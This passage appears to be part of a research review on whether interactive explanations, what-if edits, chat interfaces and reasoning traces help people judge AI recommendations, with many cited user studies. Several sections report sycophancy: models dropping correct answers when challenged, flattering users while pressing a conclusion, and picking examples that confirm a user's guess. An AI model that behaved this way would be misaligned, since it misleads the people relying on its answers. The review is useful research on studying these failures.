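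Everyone then answered 12 questions about how the algorithm would behave. Some asked which of several changes would most improve an applicant's chances, and others asked how the algorithm would classify a new applicant. People could answer such questions correctly without having learned anything, since most would guess that better grades help. Cheng and colleagues therefore hid the names of some attributes and asked three of the 12 questions about those attributes. A typical one asked what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70, which nobody could answer from prior beliefs about university admissions.

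| What participants had | Right answers out of 12 | Extra minutes compared with the control group |
|---|---:|---:|
| List of attributes (control group) | 4.6 | – |
| Fixed applicants | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| Fixed applicants with bar chart | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Editable applicant | 6.9 | 5.2 |
| Editable applicant with bar chart | 7.5 | 7.1 |

People gave about two more right answers when they could edit the applicant than when they could only browse fixed applicants, but they took nearly five minutes longer. They also rated their own understanding about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. Their trust in the algorithm did not change. Some participants said they were uneasy about a machine making such decisions, however well it worked.

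Participants in this experiment predicted the algorithm's output and did not have to decide whom to admit. The researchers generated the applicants from published statistics, and two of the researchers labelled each applicant from their own experience of admissions, so there was no record of who would have done well as a student. The results show that people learned to predict the algorithm, but not whether they could recognise its mistakes. This is therefore compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that people with a console made no better decisions.

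The gain in understanding may also come partly from extra information, because a person who can edit an applicant can see as many examples as she likes, not just those in a fixed set. Kölmel and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by giving all participants the same ten cases and letting them request as many sets of counterfactual explanations as they wanted. The 64 participants, students of technical subjects, each had 30 minutes to work out which features determined a model's output. The features were called A to E, so prior knowledge didn't help. The settings that controlled the search for explanations stayed fixed in one group, the system varied them at random in another, and participants in the third chose their own.

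| Average result | Fixed settings | Random settings | User's own settings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Objective understanding (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |

People who controlled the settings explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, measured by the cases they opened and the explanations they requested, but their understanding was no better. They rated their own understanding significantly lower and found the work more demanding and frustrating. They also excluded features from the search more than twice as often as the random settings did. The researchers suspect they did this to simplify the task.

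The experiment had only about 21 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest difference in understanding. It also tested control over the search for counterfactual explanations rather than direct editing of a case, so it does not overturn Cheng and colleagues' result, but it makes that result harder to credit to control alone. Kölmel and colleagues, like Cheng and colleagues, had people study a model's behaviour without using its output to make decisions.

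In a third experiment, interactive features made people more satisfied but did not improve their objective understanding. Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations*, tested four versions of a car insurance website with 80 people who were not experts in insurance or machine learning. All versions showed how much each fact about the driver and the car affected the price. Some also let people rearrange this display and see examples of how the price would change if one fact were different. Background information about the model and about insurance also raised satisfaction, and its effect on understanding was close to significant. A sentence of background, such as why insurers care where a car is parked, may therefore help newcomers as much as interactive controls do.

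### Letting an algorithm choose the edit

A newcomer who does not know what to change could let an algorithm find a counterfactual explanation, which is a small change to the inputs that would alter the prediction. The algorithm needs a definition of "small". Paying off $5,000 of debt may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another, but a fixed formula treats the change as the same size for both. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) criticises this assumption and presents Feature Space Navigator, a tool that lets the user choose the changes. Its evaluation so far consists of worked examples on standard datasets, with user studies left for later. Such studies are rare in this field. In a 2023 count cited by Röber, Goedhart and colleagues in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (2026), only 7% of papers proposing ways to generate counterfactual explanations tested them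 on users.

*Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) did test counterfactual explanations on decisions. Its 559 participants each rated, from 0 to 10, how likely each of 30 defendants was to commit another crime before trial. One group saw only the defendant's details, and a second also saw a model's risk score. Two more groups saw the score with three counterfactual explanations, such as a version of the defendant with fewer prior convictions whom the model would have rated low risk. The remaining two groups saw the score with feature attributions.

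The researchers scored each prediction as 1 minus the square of its error. If a person put the risk at 70% and the defendant reoffended, the error was 0.3 and the score was 0.91. The model alone averaged 0.80. People who saw its risk score without an explanation averaged 0.76, and those who also saw counterfactual explanations averaged 0.74 or 0.75. None of the four kinds of explanation led to significantly better predictions than the risk score alone. In every group, people's confidence was unrelated to how well they had done.

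When the model's score was a false alarm or a missed risk, people did significantly better if they had seen counterfactual explanations in which any of the six features could change. This is encouraging if the explanations helped them recognise mistakes, as a probing tool should. But people who gave less weight to every score would also do better when the model was wrong, and worse when it was right. The lack of any overall gain fits this second account at least as well. The researchers also made many comparisons, so a single significant result could be due to chance.

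Participants complained that some of the altered defendants in the counterfactual explanations had implausible numbers of convictions, unrelated crimes or very different ages, and at least one participant began to ignore the explanations. The algorithm chose its examples partly at random and could set the age anywhere from 18 to 96. Another participant objected that the explanations showed how the prediction could have been different but not why the model made the prediction it did.

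Röber and colleagues tested a format that might be more helpful, the interval counterfactual, which gives a range of altered cases instead of the single case in an ordinary counterfactual explanation. In the two-input loan model, the officer could learn from it that any income below $40,000 would lead to refusal for an applicant with a good history, without having to make a series of edits.

In one experiment, 236 people estimated house prices with a model's help. Those who saw interval counterfactuals made significantly smaller errors than those who saw the model's prediction without an explanation. Ordinary counterfactuals and feature attributions had no significant effect. However, errors did not differ significantly between the three kinds of explanation, so the experiment does not establish that interval counterfactuals are better than the other two.

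It is also unclear why the interval group did better. In a second round, people saw new houses without the model's predictions and estimated both the price and the model's prediction. No group was significantly better than another at either. In a third round, they chose for each house whether to let the model estimate the price or estimate it themselves. The interval group chose the model significantly more often, but only when they could see all the information about the house. People generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves, so the interval group may have done better in the first round by staying closer to the model's figure.

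How much people trust a model beforehand may also affect what they get from an explanation. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment on software that predicts how ongoing business processes will turn out. Counterfactual explanations improved performance mainly among people who had been led to think the model was not very accurate. This group also did better overall than people who believed it was highly accurate, even with the same explanations. The researchers think this group examined the explanations more critically. If so, the same tool could help a sceptical officer more than a trusting one.

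### Telling an image classifier where to look

Few people could usefully change an image's pixels by hand, so images need a different kind of edit. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) presents an interface for a model that identifies birds. The model divides a photograph into a grid of 49 patches and compares them with patches from similar photographs of known species. Users can select which patches the model should compare. In one example, the model compared only patches of the bird's body and wrongly identified a cardinal as a summer tanager. When a user included the beak, the model identified the bird correctly.

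Eighteen people with a background in machine learning made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept the model's first answer, which was right for half of the photographs. In some sessions they saw a fixed explanation, which showed similar photographs with the matching patches marked. In others they could also redirect the model and see its new answer, which they did about twice per photograph. They decided correctly 72.68% of the time with fixed explanations and 73.57% with interactive ones, but the difference was not significant.

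Acceptance rates for right and wrong answers also changed little. With the interactive explanations, people accepted 86.8% of right answers, up from 85.2% with the fixed ones, and 40.6% of wrong answers, up from 39.9%. These rates give a sensitivity of about 1.35 for the interactive explanations and 1.30 for the fixed ones.

What happened after an edit mattered more:

| The model's first answer | Its answer after the edit | Right decisions about the first answer |
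|---|---|---:|
| Right | Stayed the same | 90.8% |
| Right | Changed to a wrong one | 75.2% |
| Wrong | Stayed the same | 52.6% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong one | 62.1% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right one | 65.4% |

People seem to have treated an answer that stayed the same after the edit as more likely to be right. When the unchanged answer was wrong, they rejected it only slightly more than half the time. Whether an unchanged answer deserves extra confidence depends on how often wrong answers change under the same edit. A model that has learned to confuse two species may still confuse them wherever the user directs its attention.

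Even when the edit led the model to the right species, people accepted its original mistake about a third of the time. They had two answers and often no independent way to choose between them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the interface could help little with this task because the birds were mostly in the centre of the picture and easy to see. Redirecting the model might help more in cluttered scenes, where it is more likely to use the wrong part of the image. The participants knew about machine learning, so unfamiliarity with such models probably doesn't explain the poor result. People who knew birds well might have done better, because they could tell a cardinal from a tanager without the model.

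### When editing the inputs should help

Users learn the most from an edit when they know, independently of the model, how the output should respond. If a loan officer changes only an applicant's sex and the recommendation flips, the model is using information that a fair lending rule excludes. She can be sure of this without knowing whether the applicant will repay. If the recommendation stays the same, however, the model may still be using something closely related to sex, such as occupation.

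Edits can also reveal that a model has the direction of an effect wrong. One participant in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues noticed that more juvenile misdemeanour charges would have lowered a defendant's risk score. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the model's other scores for young offenders, although it does not show that this defendant's score was too high or too low.

The user can be wrong about the rule, though, so a surprising response is a reason to investigate the model and only sometimes a reason to overrule it. A physician might have dismissed how the pneumonia model handled asthma as an error, when it probably reflected a real pattern in the data. The students who objected to Liu and colleagues' model may have made the same mistake.

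Another good use is to correct an input. If the officer has seen a payslip for $30,000, she can enter that figure and get the score that the model should have given. The new information comes from the payslip, and the edit shows how it changes the score. Liu, Ibrahim, Röber and their colleagues did not plant false entries or known bad rules in their experiments, so the results do not show how well people would find either.

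She can also edit the inputs to learn which facts are worth checking. Suppose she trusts the good credit history but is unsure of the income. If the income could be anywhere between $45,000 and $55,000, the probability ranges from 0.56 to 0.68 and the recommendation is always approval, so a more exact figure would not change it. If the income could be as low as $30,000, the possible incomes include $40,000, where the recommendation flips, and she should ask the employer before she decides.

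## Asking a model to explain itself in conversation

An officer who does not know which input to edit can ask a question instead. Her software might produce the reply in either of two ways, which can look identical on screen. With a chat layer such as TalkToModel, a language model turns her question into a computation on the separate model that scored the application, then puts the result into words. With self-explanation, the same language model that made the recommendation answers her question by generating more text.

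### One question, two kinds of reply

Suppose the recommendation is to refuse an applicant who owes $20,000, and the officer types, "Would he get the loan if he owed less?"

In a chat layer, the language model first has to choose a computation, because "less" doesn't specify an amount. It might try $15,000, or search for the smallest reduction that would flip the recommendation. If it tries $15,000, the scoring model processes the altered application and recommends approval. The language model then writes, "Yes. With $15,000 of debt the recommendation would be approval, because he could afford the repayments." Everything before "because" reports the result of the computation, but the language model added the reason itself, since the computation did not assess what he could afford.

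In self-explanation, the language model takes the applicant's file, its earlier refusal and the new question as one long text and continues it. The reply may be the same word for word, but the system has not processed an application with $15,000 of debt. The officer could check the reply by entering the altered file in a new conversation. If the model still recommended refusal, she would know the explanation was wrong.

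| Stage | What can go wrong in a chat layer | What can go wrong in self-explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the question | The language model picks the wrong computation, applicant or amount | The question itself makes the model change its answer |
| Producing the result | The explanation method is unfaithful, or the altered case is unrealistic | Nothing tests the altered case, so the stated effect may not be the real one |
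| Writing the reply | The text adds reasons that the computation did not supply | The reasons are plausible but did not produce the recommendation |

Designers can add safeguards to a chat layer, though some can hide flaws in the model. Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025), in *Show Me How*, built a chatbot on top of a neural network that predicts heart disease. Its language model calls tools that run the network and search for counterfactual explanations, and a further check tests whether the advice is practical. Their guidelines also recommend hand-written rules to remove counter-intuitive suggestions. In their example, a search for ways to lower an overweight young patient's predicted risk of diabetes suggests less exercise. Removing that suggestion helps a patient who wants advice, but a doctor deciding whether to believe the prediction would want to see it, because it is a sign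 that the model has learned something wrong about exercise.

### A chat layer for loan decisions

Early results for TalkToModel were encouraging. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports that most participants in TalkToModel's evaluation, published in 2023, preferred it to the alternative and performed better with it. But those participants were answering questions about a model, not using its output to make decisions.

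He and colleagues had 306 participants each judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with a model's recommendation. The researchers chose the applications so that the model judged seven correctly and three incorrectly. In a pilot study, people working alone were right about 60% of the time.

One group saw only the recommendation. A second also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including feature attributions, a counterfactual and what-if edits. A third got the same explanations from a scripted chatbot with buttons and menus. A fourth used a version of that chatbot that steered people back to the three features they had named as most important, a form of evaluative decision support. The last group typed questions to an assistant built on GPT-4, which ran the matching explanation method and described the result.

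| What participants had | Minutes | Accuracy | Agreement with the model | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Recommendation only | 22 | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% |
| Scripted chatbot | 52 | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% |
| Chatbot that raised the user's own criteria | 45 | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% |
| Language-model assistant | 62 | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% |

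Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group scored below the model's 70%. All four groups that had explanations agreed with the model significantly more, and their relative self-reliance was significantly lower. People with the language-model assistant spent nearly three times as long as those who saw only the recommendation. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer only 11% of the time.

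Everyone judged the same ten applications, with only two possible answers, so the averages also show roughly how many right and wrong recommendations people accepted. With the recommendation alone, they accepted about 5.3 of the seven right ones and 2.1 of the three wrong ones. With the language-model assistant, they accepted about 6.1 and 2.8. Underreliance therefore fell from about 24% to 13%, while overreliance rose from about 70% to 93%. Accuracy barely changed because the extra right recommendations people accepted were almost cancelled out by the extra wrong ones. At these rates, the assistant would have led to worse decisions than the recommendation alone if the model had been right less than about 67% of the time.

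These results warrant some caution because each person's relative self-reliance depends on at most three wrong recommendations, and the model was highly confident about two of them. The researchers recruited the language-model assistant group later, as a follow-up, rather than randomly assigning people to it alongside the other groups. That group's relative self-reliance was significantly lower than the dashboard group's, but not significantly lower than the scripted chatbot groups'. The evidence that explanations of some kind increased overreliance is therefore stronger than the evidence that fluent conversation made it worse.

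He and colleagues found that people who used the scripted chatbots did not rate their understanding of the system significantly higher than people who used the dashboard. They write in their abstract that the conversational interface can give people a better understanding than the dashboard does, but the small advantage they mention in their discussion could easily be due to chance. They also mention higher trust in the abstract. The dashboard and scripted chatbot groups scored higher than people who saw only the recommendation on one of three trust scales, which measures how understandable and predictable people find the system. None of the scales showed a significant difference between chatbot and dashboard.

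The researchers also measured understanding objectively, by asking people which three features had most influenced their decisions and comparing the answers with the model's own feature attributions. People with the language-model assistant matched the model significantly less well than any other group with explanations. The test is imperfect, because someone who understood the model but disagreed with it would also score badly. But disagreement can hardly explain this result, since these people agreed with the model's recommendations 89% of the time. They seem to have accepted its conclusions without absorbing the reasons for them, even though they requested feature attributions more often than people with the scripted chatbots did.

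Their messages may help explain this. The 61 people in this group typed 1,946 messages, about three per application, and some asked for the assistant's opinion, such as "Do you think the loan application is creditworthy?" None of the five explanation methods can answer that question. Any opinion in a reply would be the language model's own text, backed by no more evidence than the recommendation the person already had, but it would appear in the same window as replies based on real computations.

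People generally reported more confidence after seeing the recommendation and explanations than before, but the groups did not differ significantly. In the group with the language-model assistant, confidence in the final decision rose over the first applications and then fell. He and colleagues suggest that these people were overconfident at first and then corrected themselves. The fall alone does not show this, because people might have lost as much confidence in their right decisions as in their wrong ones.

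### When people can beat the model

Perhaps conversation would help more if people had a real chance of spotting the model's mistakes. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) set up such a task in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* Forty-two people predicted how many bicycles a rental service would rent out in a given hour, with help from a model whose graphs showed what each feature contributed to its predictions. The researchers deliberately weakened the model by training it on too little data. This raised its average error from about 80 bicycles to 130 and produced patterns that anyone might question, such as higher demand in strong winds.

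Participants first practised on 16 cases and learned the true answer after each. During practice, half of them could question a language-model assistant with access to the model, and the other half could consult a written page of questions and answers on the same topics. Everyone then predicted new cases without the assistant, the page or any feedback.

| Average result | Chat assistant | Written page | Comparison |
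|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Error in bicycles | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 (model alone) |
| Questions about how the model works | 50% right | 47% right | 20% (guessing) |
| Questions about where the model fails | 34% right | 31% right | 17% (guessing) |

People in both groups beat the model, but those who had used the chat assistant did no better than those who had read the page. Kruschel and colleagues write that they would not expect a much larger sample to change this, but their sample is too small to rule out a useful benefit from chat. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from an error about 10 bicycles smaller with chat to one about 15 bicycles larger, and people beat the model by only 21 bicycles.

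It is also unclear why people beat the model, because the experiment had no group without assistance. Everyone saw the graphs and got feedback during practice. The researchers had told them the model was imperfect, and it was badly wrong on half of the practice cases. Participants also knew from experience that few people cycle in a gale. They might have done just as well without a chat assistant or a written page, and the researchers plan a larger study with a no-assistance group to test this.

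### "Are you sure?"

When a language model explains its answer, the user can challenge it and see how it responds. In the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues asked models to classify texts and then challenged their answers. The models often changed their answers, and accuracy tended to fall. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) attribute this partly to training on human ratings, because raters sometimes prefer an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one.

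They tested four newer models on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. After each answer, they replied either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!", with no further information.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers lost after "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost after "You are wrong!" | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
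| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 lost more than half of its right answers after the milder challenge but far fewer after the blunt one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern. The two models had almost the same initial accuracy, so a user could not have predicted from it how each would respond. The tests date from February 2026 or earlier, and later models may behave differently.

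A model's response to "Are you sure?" is useful if it helps the user distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When GPT-5.2 switched between a right and a wrong answer after this question, its original answer had been right in 72 of 78 cases, so a user who took the switch as an admission of error would nearly always have been misled. With Gemini 3 Pro, seven of the nine switches were corrections, so a switch was worth taking seriously. But Gemini usually repeated its answer, which gave the user little new information. If we assume that the answers that stayed wrong also stayed the same, a repeated answer had about an 87% chance of being right, compared with 84.5% before the question.

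Other tests also give mixed results. In *TRUTH DECAY* (2025), up to 50% of initially wrong answers changed over several turns of conversation, but only about 10% of right ones did, so a change was a useful sign that the first answer was wrong. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3 changed 27% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones when asked if it was sure. After a casually confident rebuttal, it changed 70% of the right answers and 97% of the wrong ones. A confident rebuttal may therefore make a model change its answer whether or not it was right. The paper recommends that users who want to correct a model start a new session and present the disagreement as something to evaluate.

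Repeating a challenge can make a model's answers worse. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers repeated the same short challenge up to nine times. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, fell from 31.5% to as low as 19.1% with "You are wrong" and from 31.6% to 26.8% with "Are you sure?" Misleading arguments are even harder to resist. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o kept its correct answer only 27% of the time after three rounds of misleading arguments.

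### Giving the model room to reconsider

Part of the damage may come from forcing models to reply too briefly. Lee (*Room to Reconsider*, 2026) challenged four small open models' answers to multiple-choice questions and varied how much the models could write before answering again. Qwen3-4B was right about 66% of the time at first. With a limit of 96 tokens (pieces of words), it corrected 12% of its wrong answers but changed 8% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell slightly. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and lost 14%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points.

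Lee gives a formula for when a challenge helps. If a is the share of answers that are right at first, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k the share of right answers that it loses, then:

**Change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k**

The change is positive when a is less than c / (c + k). In Saadat and Nemzer's results, Gemini 3 Pro corrected 23% of its wrong answers and abandoned 1% of its right ones after "Are you sure?", so the challenge would have helped at any initial accuracy below about 95%. For GPT-5.2, the limit was 14%. The rule also implies that a challenge is more likely to hurt a more accurate model, because it has more right answers to abandon and fewer wrong ones to fix.

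A longer reply gives the model a chance to work through the question again, so a user who asks for a quick yes or no may get the least useful response. Even with long replies, Qwen3-4B switched away from 11% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%. The wording of a reply can also mislead. Another model, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80% of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right", yet changed only 20% of its right answers. A user who stopped reading there would often have thought that the model had withdrawn an answer that it went on to repeat. All four models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the exact rates may not apply to those.

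### Whether users end up with better answers

Those tests measured only the models' answers. Experiments with people suggest that conversation can improve decisions, but mostly by giving people information they lack.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make economic decisions, such as forecasting share prices or dividing money. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. In tasks with a correct answer, chatting improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chat. Chatting also made people more confident, including in tasks with no correct answer.

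This happened even though the chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. People who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together, although most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had expected them to move further apart. They ended up closest when the chatbot stated more facts or mentioned a number near the correct answer, but the time they spent chatting made no difference. This suggests that people benefited more from what they read than from the back-and-forth. The experiment did not test this directly, because it had no group that received one written answer without a chance to reply.

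Conversation may help people more when they have relevant knowledge of their own. *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (Sheffer, Miron and colleagues, 2025) studied 30 medical students who answered paediatric questions, discussed some of them with GPT-4 Turbo and answered again. Accuracy rose after discussion for both the stronger and the weaker partner. The researchers argue that discussion helps when one partner tends to be right where the other is unsure, because the unsure partner then has good reason to defer. They found no such pattern when they paired language models with each other. The weaker model improved from 72% to 78%, but the stronger one fell from 80% to 78%.

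The students chose which questions to discuss, and a student who copied GPT-4 Turbo's answer whenever unsure might also have improved. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024), an exploratory study of graduate admissions decisions, also reported encouraging results on accuracy and reliance. Its assistant identified the points on which the person and the model disagreed, and it could revise its own suggestion during the discussion.

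Results were less favourable when people knew little about the subject. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people to question GPT-4 about difficult problems that it answered correctly 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Neither this nor a second procedure, which guided people's online research, helped overall.

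Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a language model had beaten both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, participants who conversed with the model for more than one turn were significantly less likely to answer correctly. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so the extra turns may not have caused the errors. But the pattern suggests that people did well in the original experiment simply by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. That strategy doesn't require questioning the model, and it helps less as models come to know more of what people know.

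People may also fail to ask about the answers they need to check. Participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) were more likely to write a follow-up question when they disagreed with the model. A loan officer who behaves this way will question the recommendations she already doubts and accept a mistaken one that looks right to her.

If she does ask, the model may respond with a more persuasive case for its answer. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 management consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned its recommendation, it produced more supporting statistics. When they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them that it had been thorough, but kept its conclusion. Whether a model holds firm like this or gives way when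 asked "Are you sure?" doesn't depend reliably on whether its answer was right, so the user can't rely on either response to judge the answer. Walsh gives no figures for how good the consultants' final choices were.

A helpful reply can also mislead if it is built around the user's guess. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence and got a new example from a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people suspect something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. The example 8, 10, 12 fits both rules, so it doesn't show which is correct.

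| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule |
|---|---:|
| Random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Told to contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| Told to validate the person enthusiastically | 11.8% |
| Told to fit the guess | 8.4% |
| No instructions about examples (GPT-5.1) | 5.9% |

Without special instructions, the chatbot did about as badly as one told to confirm people's guesses, and it raised their confidence by a similar amount. The comparison with random numbers was exploratory, but the gap was large.

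Batista and Griffiths show that even a perfectly rational person would fall into this trap. Suppose she forms a guess h* in proportion to her beliefs after seeing some data d₀, and the chatbot then draws its next example d₁ from cases that fit h*. If she believes that the example comes from the world at large, her expected belief in any rule h does not change:

**E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)**

The examples follow exactly the pattern her beliefs predict, so on average she learns nothing from them about the true rule. Yet she becomes more certain of her initial guess as fitting examples accumulate. The same could happen to an officer who suspects that debt explains most defaults and asks an assistant for cases that illustrate it. Even if every case is real, the officer would learn more from a random sample of the bank's past loans.

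## Reading and stepping through a model's written reasoning

A user can also probe a language model without asking further questions, by reading the reasoning trace behind an answer. A loan officer who reads one may find a wrong figure or a bad inference. But she may also accept the recommendation simply because the trace makes it seem carefully thought out.

### What the user sees

The software may show the raw trace, a summary of it, or an explanation that a model wrote after the answer. In the invented example below, an applicant earns $3,000 a month, and the bank refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income. His file still lists a car loan that he has paid off.

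| What the officer sees | Text |
|---|---|
| Raw trace | "Payments are $1,350 on $3,000, so 45%. The limit is 40%. Wait, the $250 car loan was due to end in March. The file still lists it, so I'll count it. Refuse." |
| Summary | "I compared the applicant's debt payments with the bank's limit and found that they exceed it." |
| Explanation written afterwards | "Refusal is correct because debt payments take up 45% of income, well above the limit of 40%." |

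Only the raw trace gives her a reason to check the car loan. Without that loan, the payments come to $1,100, or 37% of income, and the applicant qualifies. However, a real trace may run to hundreds of lines, and she could easily miss the one that matters.

Summaries can also leave out the working. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) gives the example of a calculus problem. In the raw trace, the model checks whether a symmetry rule applies, derives the rule and then works through the integral line by line. The summary states the rule, then skips to the answer with the words "After performing the necessary calculations, we find". Someone who knows calculus could check the working in the raw trace but would find almost none to check in the summary.

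A bank that builds its own software may be able to show its staff more of a model's reasoning than a chatbot's website does, depending on the provider. According to the March 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic gave software developers the raw trace but showed its chat users only a summary, while xAI gave developers no trace.

A raw trace may not reflect how the model produced its answer, but it can still be useful. If every step of the argument is correct, the argument supports its conclusion even if the model reached that conclusion another way.

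### Finding a way through a long trace

Much of a long trace may be repetition. In one example in *ReTrace*, a model works out how much more money a girl needs for a $100 wallet. It gets the answer, $5, early on, then recalculates, rereads the question and sets up an equation, getting $5 each time. These checks all rely on the same reading of the question, so they would probably repeat any misreading, even though they may look reassuring.

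ReTrace shows each phase of a model's reasoning as a block with a one-sentence summary. Clicking a block reveals smaller blocks, and clicking those reveals the original text. In an experiment, 18 people each read three reasoning traces, one as plain text, one as nested blocks and one with the blocks along a timeline.

| Result | Plain text | Nested blocks | Timeline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quality of people's summaries of the model's strategy (median, out of 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
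| Error in estimating how much of the trace was checking (median, percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Perceived workload (median, out of 100) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Judged correctly whether the model's answer was right | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The blocks helped people see how the model had approached the problem, although the second result means little because both layouts showed the proportion of checking directly. The blocks did not help people judge the answer, but there was hardly any room for improvement. One question, which most adults can answer without reading any reasoning, asked how many clips a girl sold altogether if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May.

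All but one participant preferred a ReTrace layout to plain text. Some began to doubt the answer when they saw the model's repeated checks, but most said that understanding the process made them more confident.

ReasonDiag also marks the steps that look wrong. Its designers tested it on 13 traces in which people had labelled the errors sentence by sentence. On average, it found 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. At those rates, a trace with ten faulty sentences would get about 26 flags, 18 of them false alarms, and two errors would be missed. GPT-5, when simply asked whether each sentence was wrong, found fewer of the errors (66%) but raised fewer false alarms, with 43% of its flags correct.

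ReasonDiag's designers accepted the false alarms because they thought that missing an error would be worse for users than checking a sound step. The tool flags a factual claim if web sources conflict or if it finds no sources, and it flags a logical step if the step leaves anything unstated. When it misjudges an early step, it often flags later steps that depend on that one, which accounted for 44% of the false alarms. A user can dismiss a run of such flags by checking the step where they began.

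The final answer can be right even when a flagged error is real, because models sometimes correct their mistakes. A mathematics student who used ReasonDiag on a 97-step trace noticed several flagged errors that the model had then tried to correct. She followed the links back from the final answer and found the mistake that had affected it. The problem required borrowing one from the thousands column, but the model had not reduced the digit there, which she could confirm by comparing the step with the problem.

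Another user traced an answer about a baseball player's 1977 season back to a sentence in the model's reasoning that described the figures as uncertain. Later steps repeated them as fact without new evidence. A reader who saw only the later steps would have had no reason to doubt the figures.

The 16 people who tried ReasonDiag rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. This rating is weak evidence that the tool improved their accuracy, since nobody did the same tasks with plain text for comparison. Users could diagnose false factual claims at once from the web evidence ReasonDiag supplied. Subtle logical errors took longer and sometimes required knowledge of the subject. The tool probably wouldn't help with the loan example, because no website lists the applicant's car payments.

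### Checking school mathematics

The strongest evidence that a better display helps people find errors comes from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. In this experiment, 125 people, mostly or entirely undergraduates, checked a language model's solutions to school mathematics problems. Each person saw ten solutions of four to seven steps and said whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. One group read plain text, and the others used the highlighted, code-like or graph version.

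| Average result | Plain text | Highlighted text | Code | Graph |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Judged correctly whether the solution was right | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Identified the faulty step | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
| Seconds per solution | 64.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 57.9 |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the graph's apparent advantage in accuracy could have come entirely from making people more suspicious. The researchers had planted an error in nine of every ten solutions, so a person who answered "wrong" every time would have scored 90%, better than any group. Someone who rejected 80% of the solutions at random would have scored 74%, and someone who rejected 95% at random would have scored 86%. Each person saw only one correct solution, so the experiment can hardly show whether the interfaces made people reject sound reasoning.

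The graph group found the faulty step 19 percentage points more often than the plain text group (second row). A general suspicion does not explain this difference, because people had to name the faulty step, and a random guess among four to seven steps would be right at most a quarter of the time.

The paper reports the same test result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for differences between the four groups in accuracy, in locating errors and in time. Three different sets of measurements would almost never produce the same value, so at least two of these results are probably wrong. The paper also compares each interactive format with plain text separately, and those tests have different values. The graph was better than plain text for locating errors (p < 0.001), and the other two interactive formats also had a significant advantage. No two formats differed significantly in time, and the three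 interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy.

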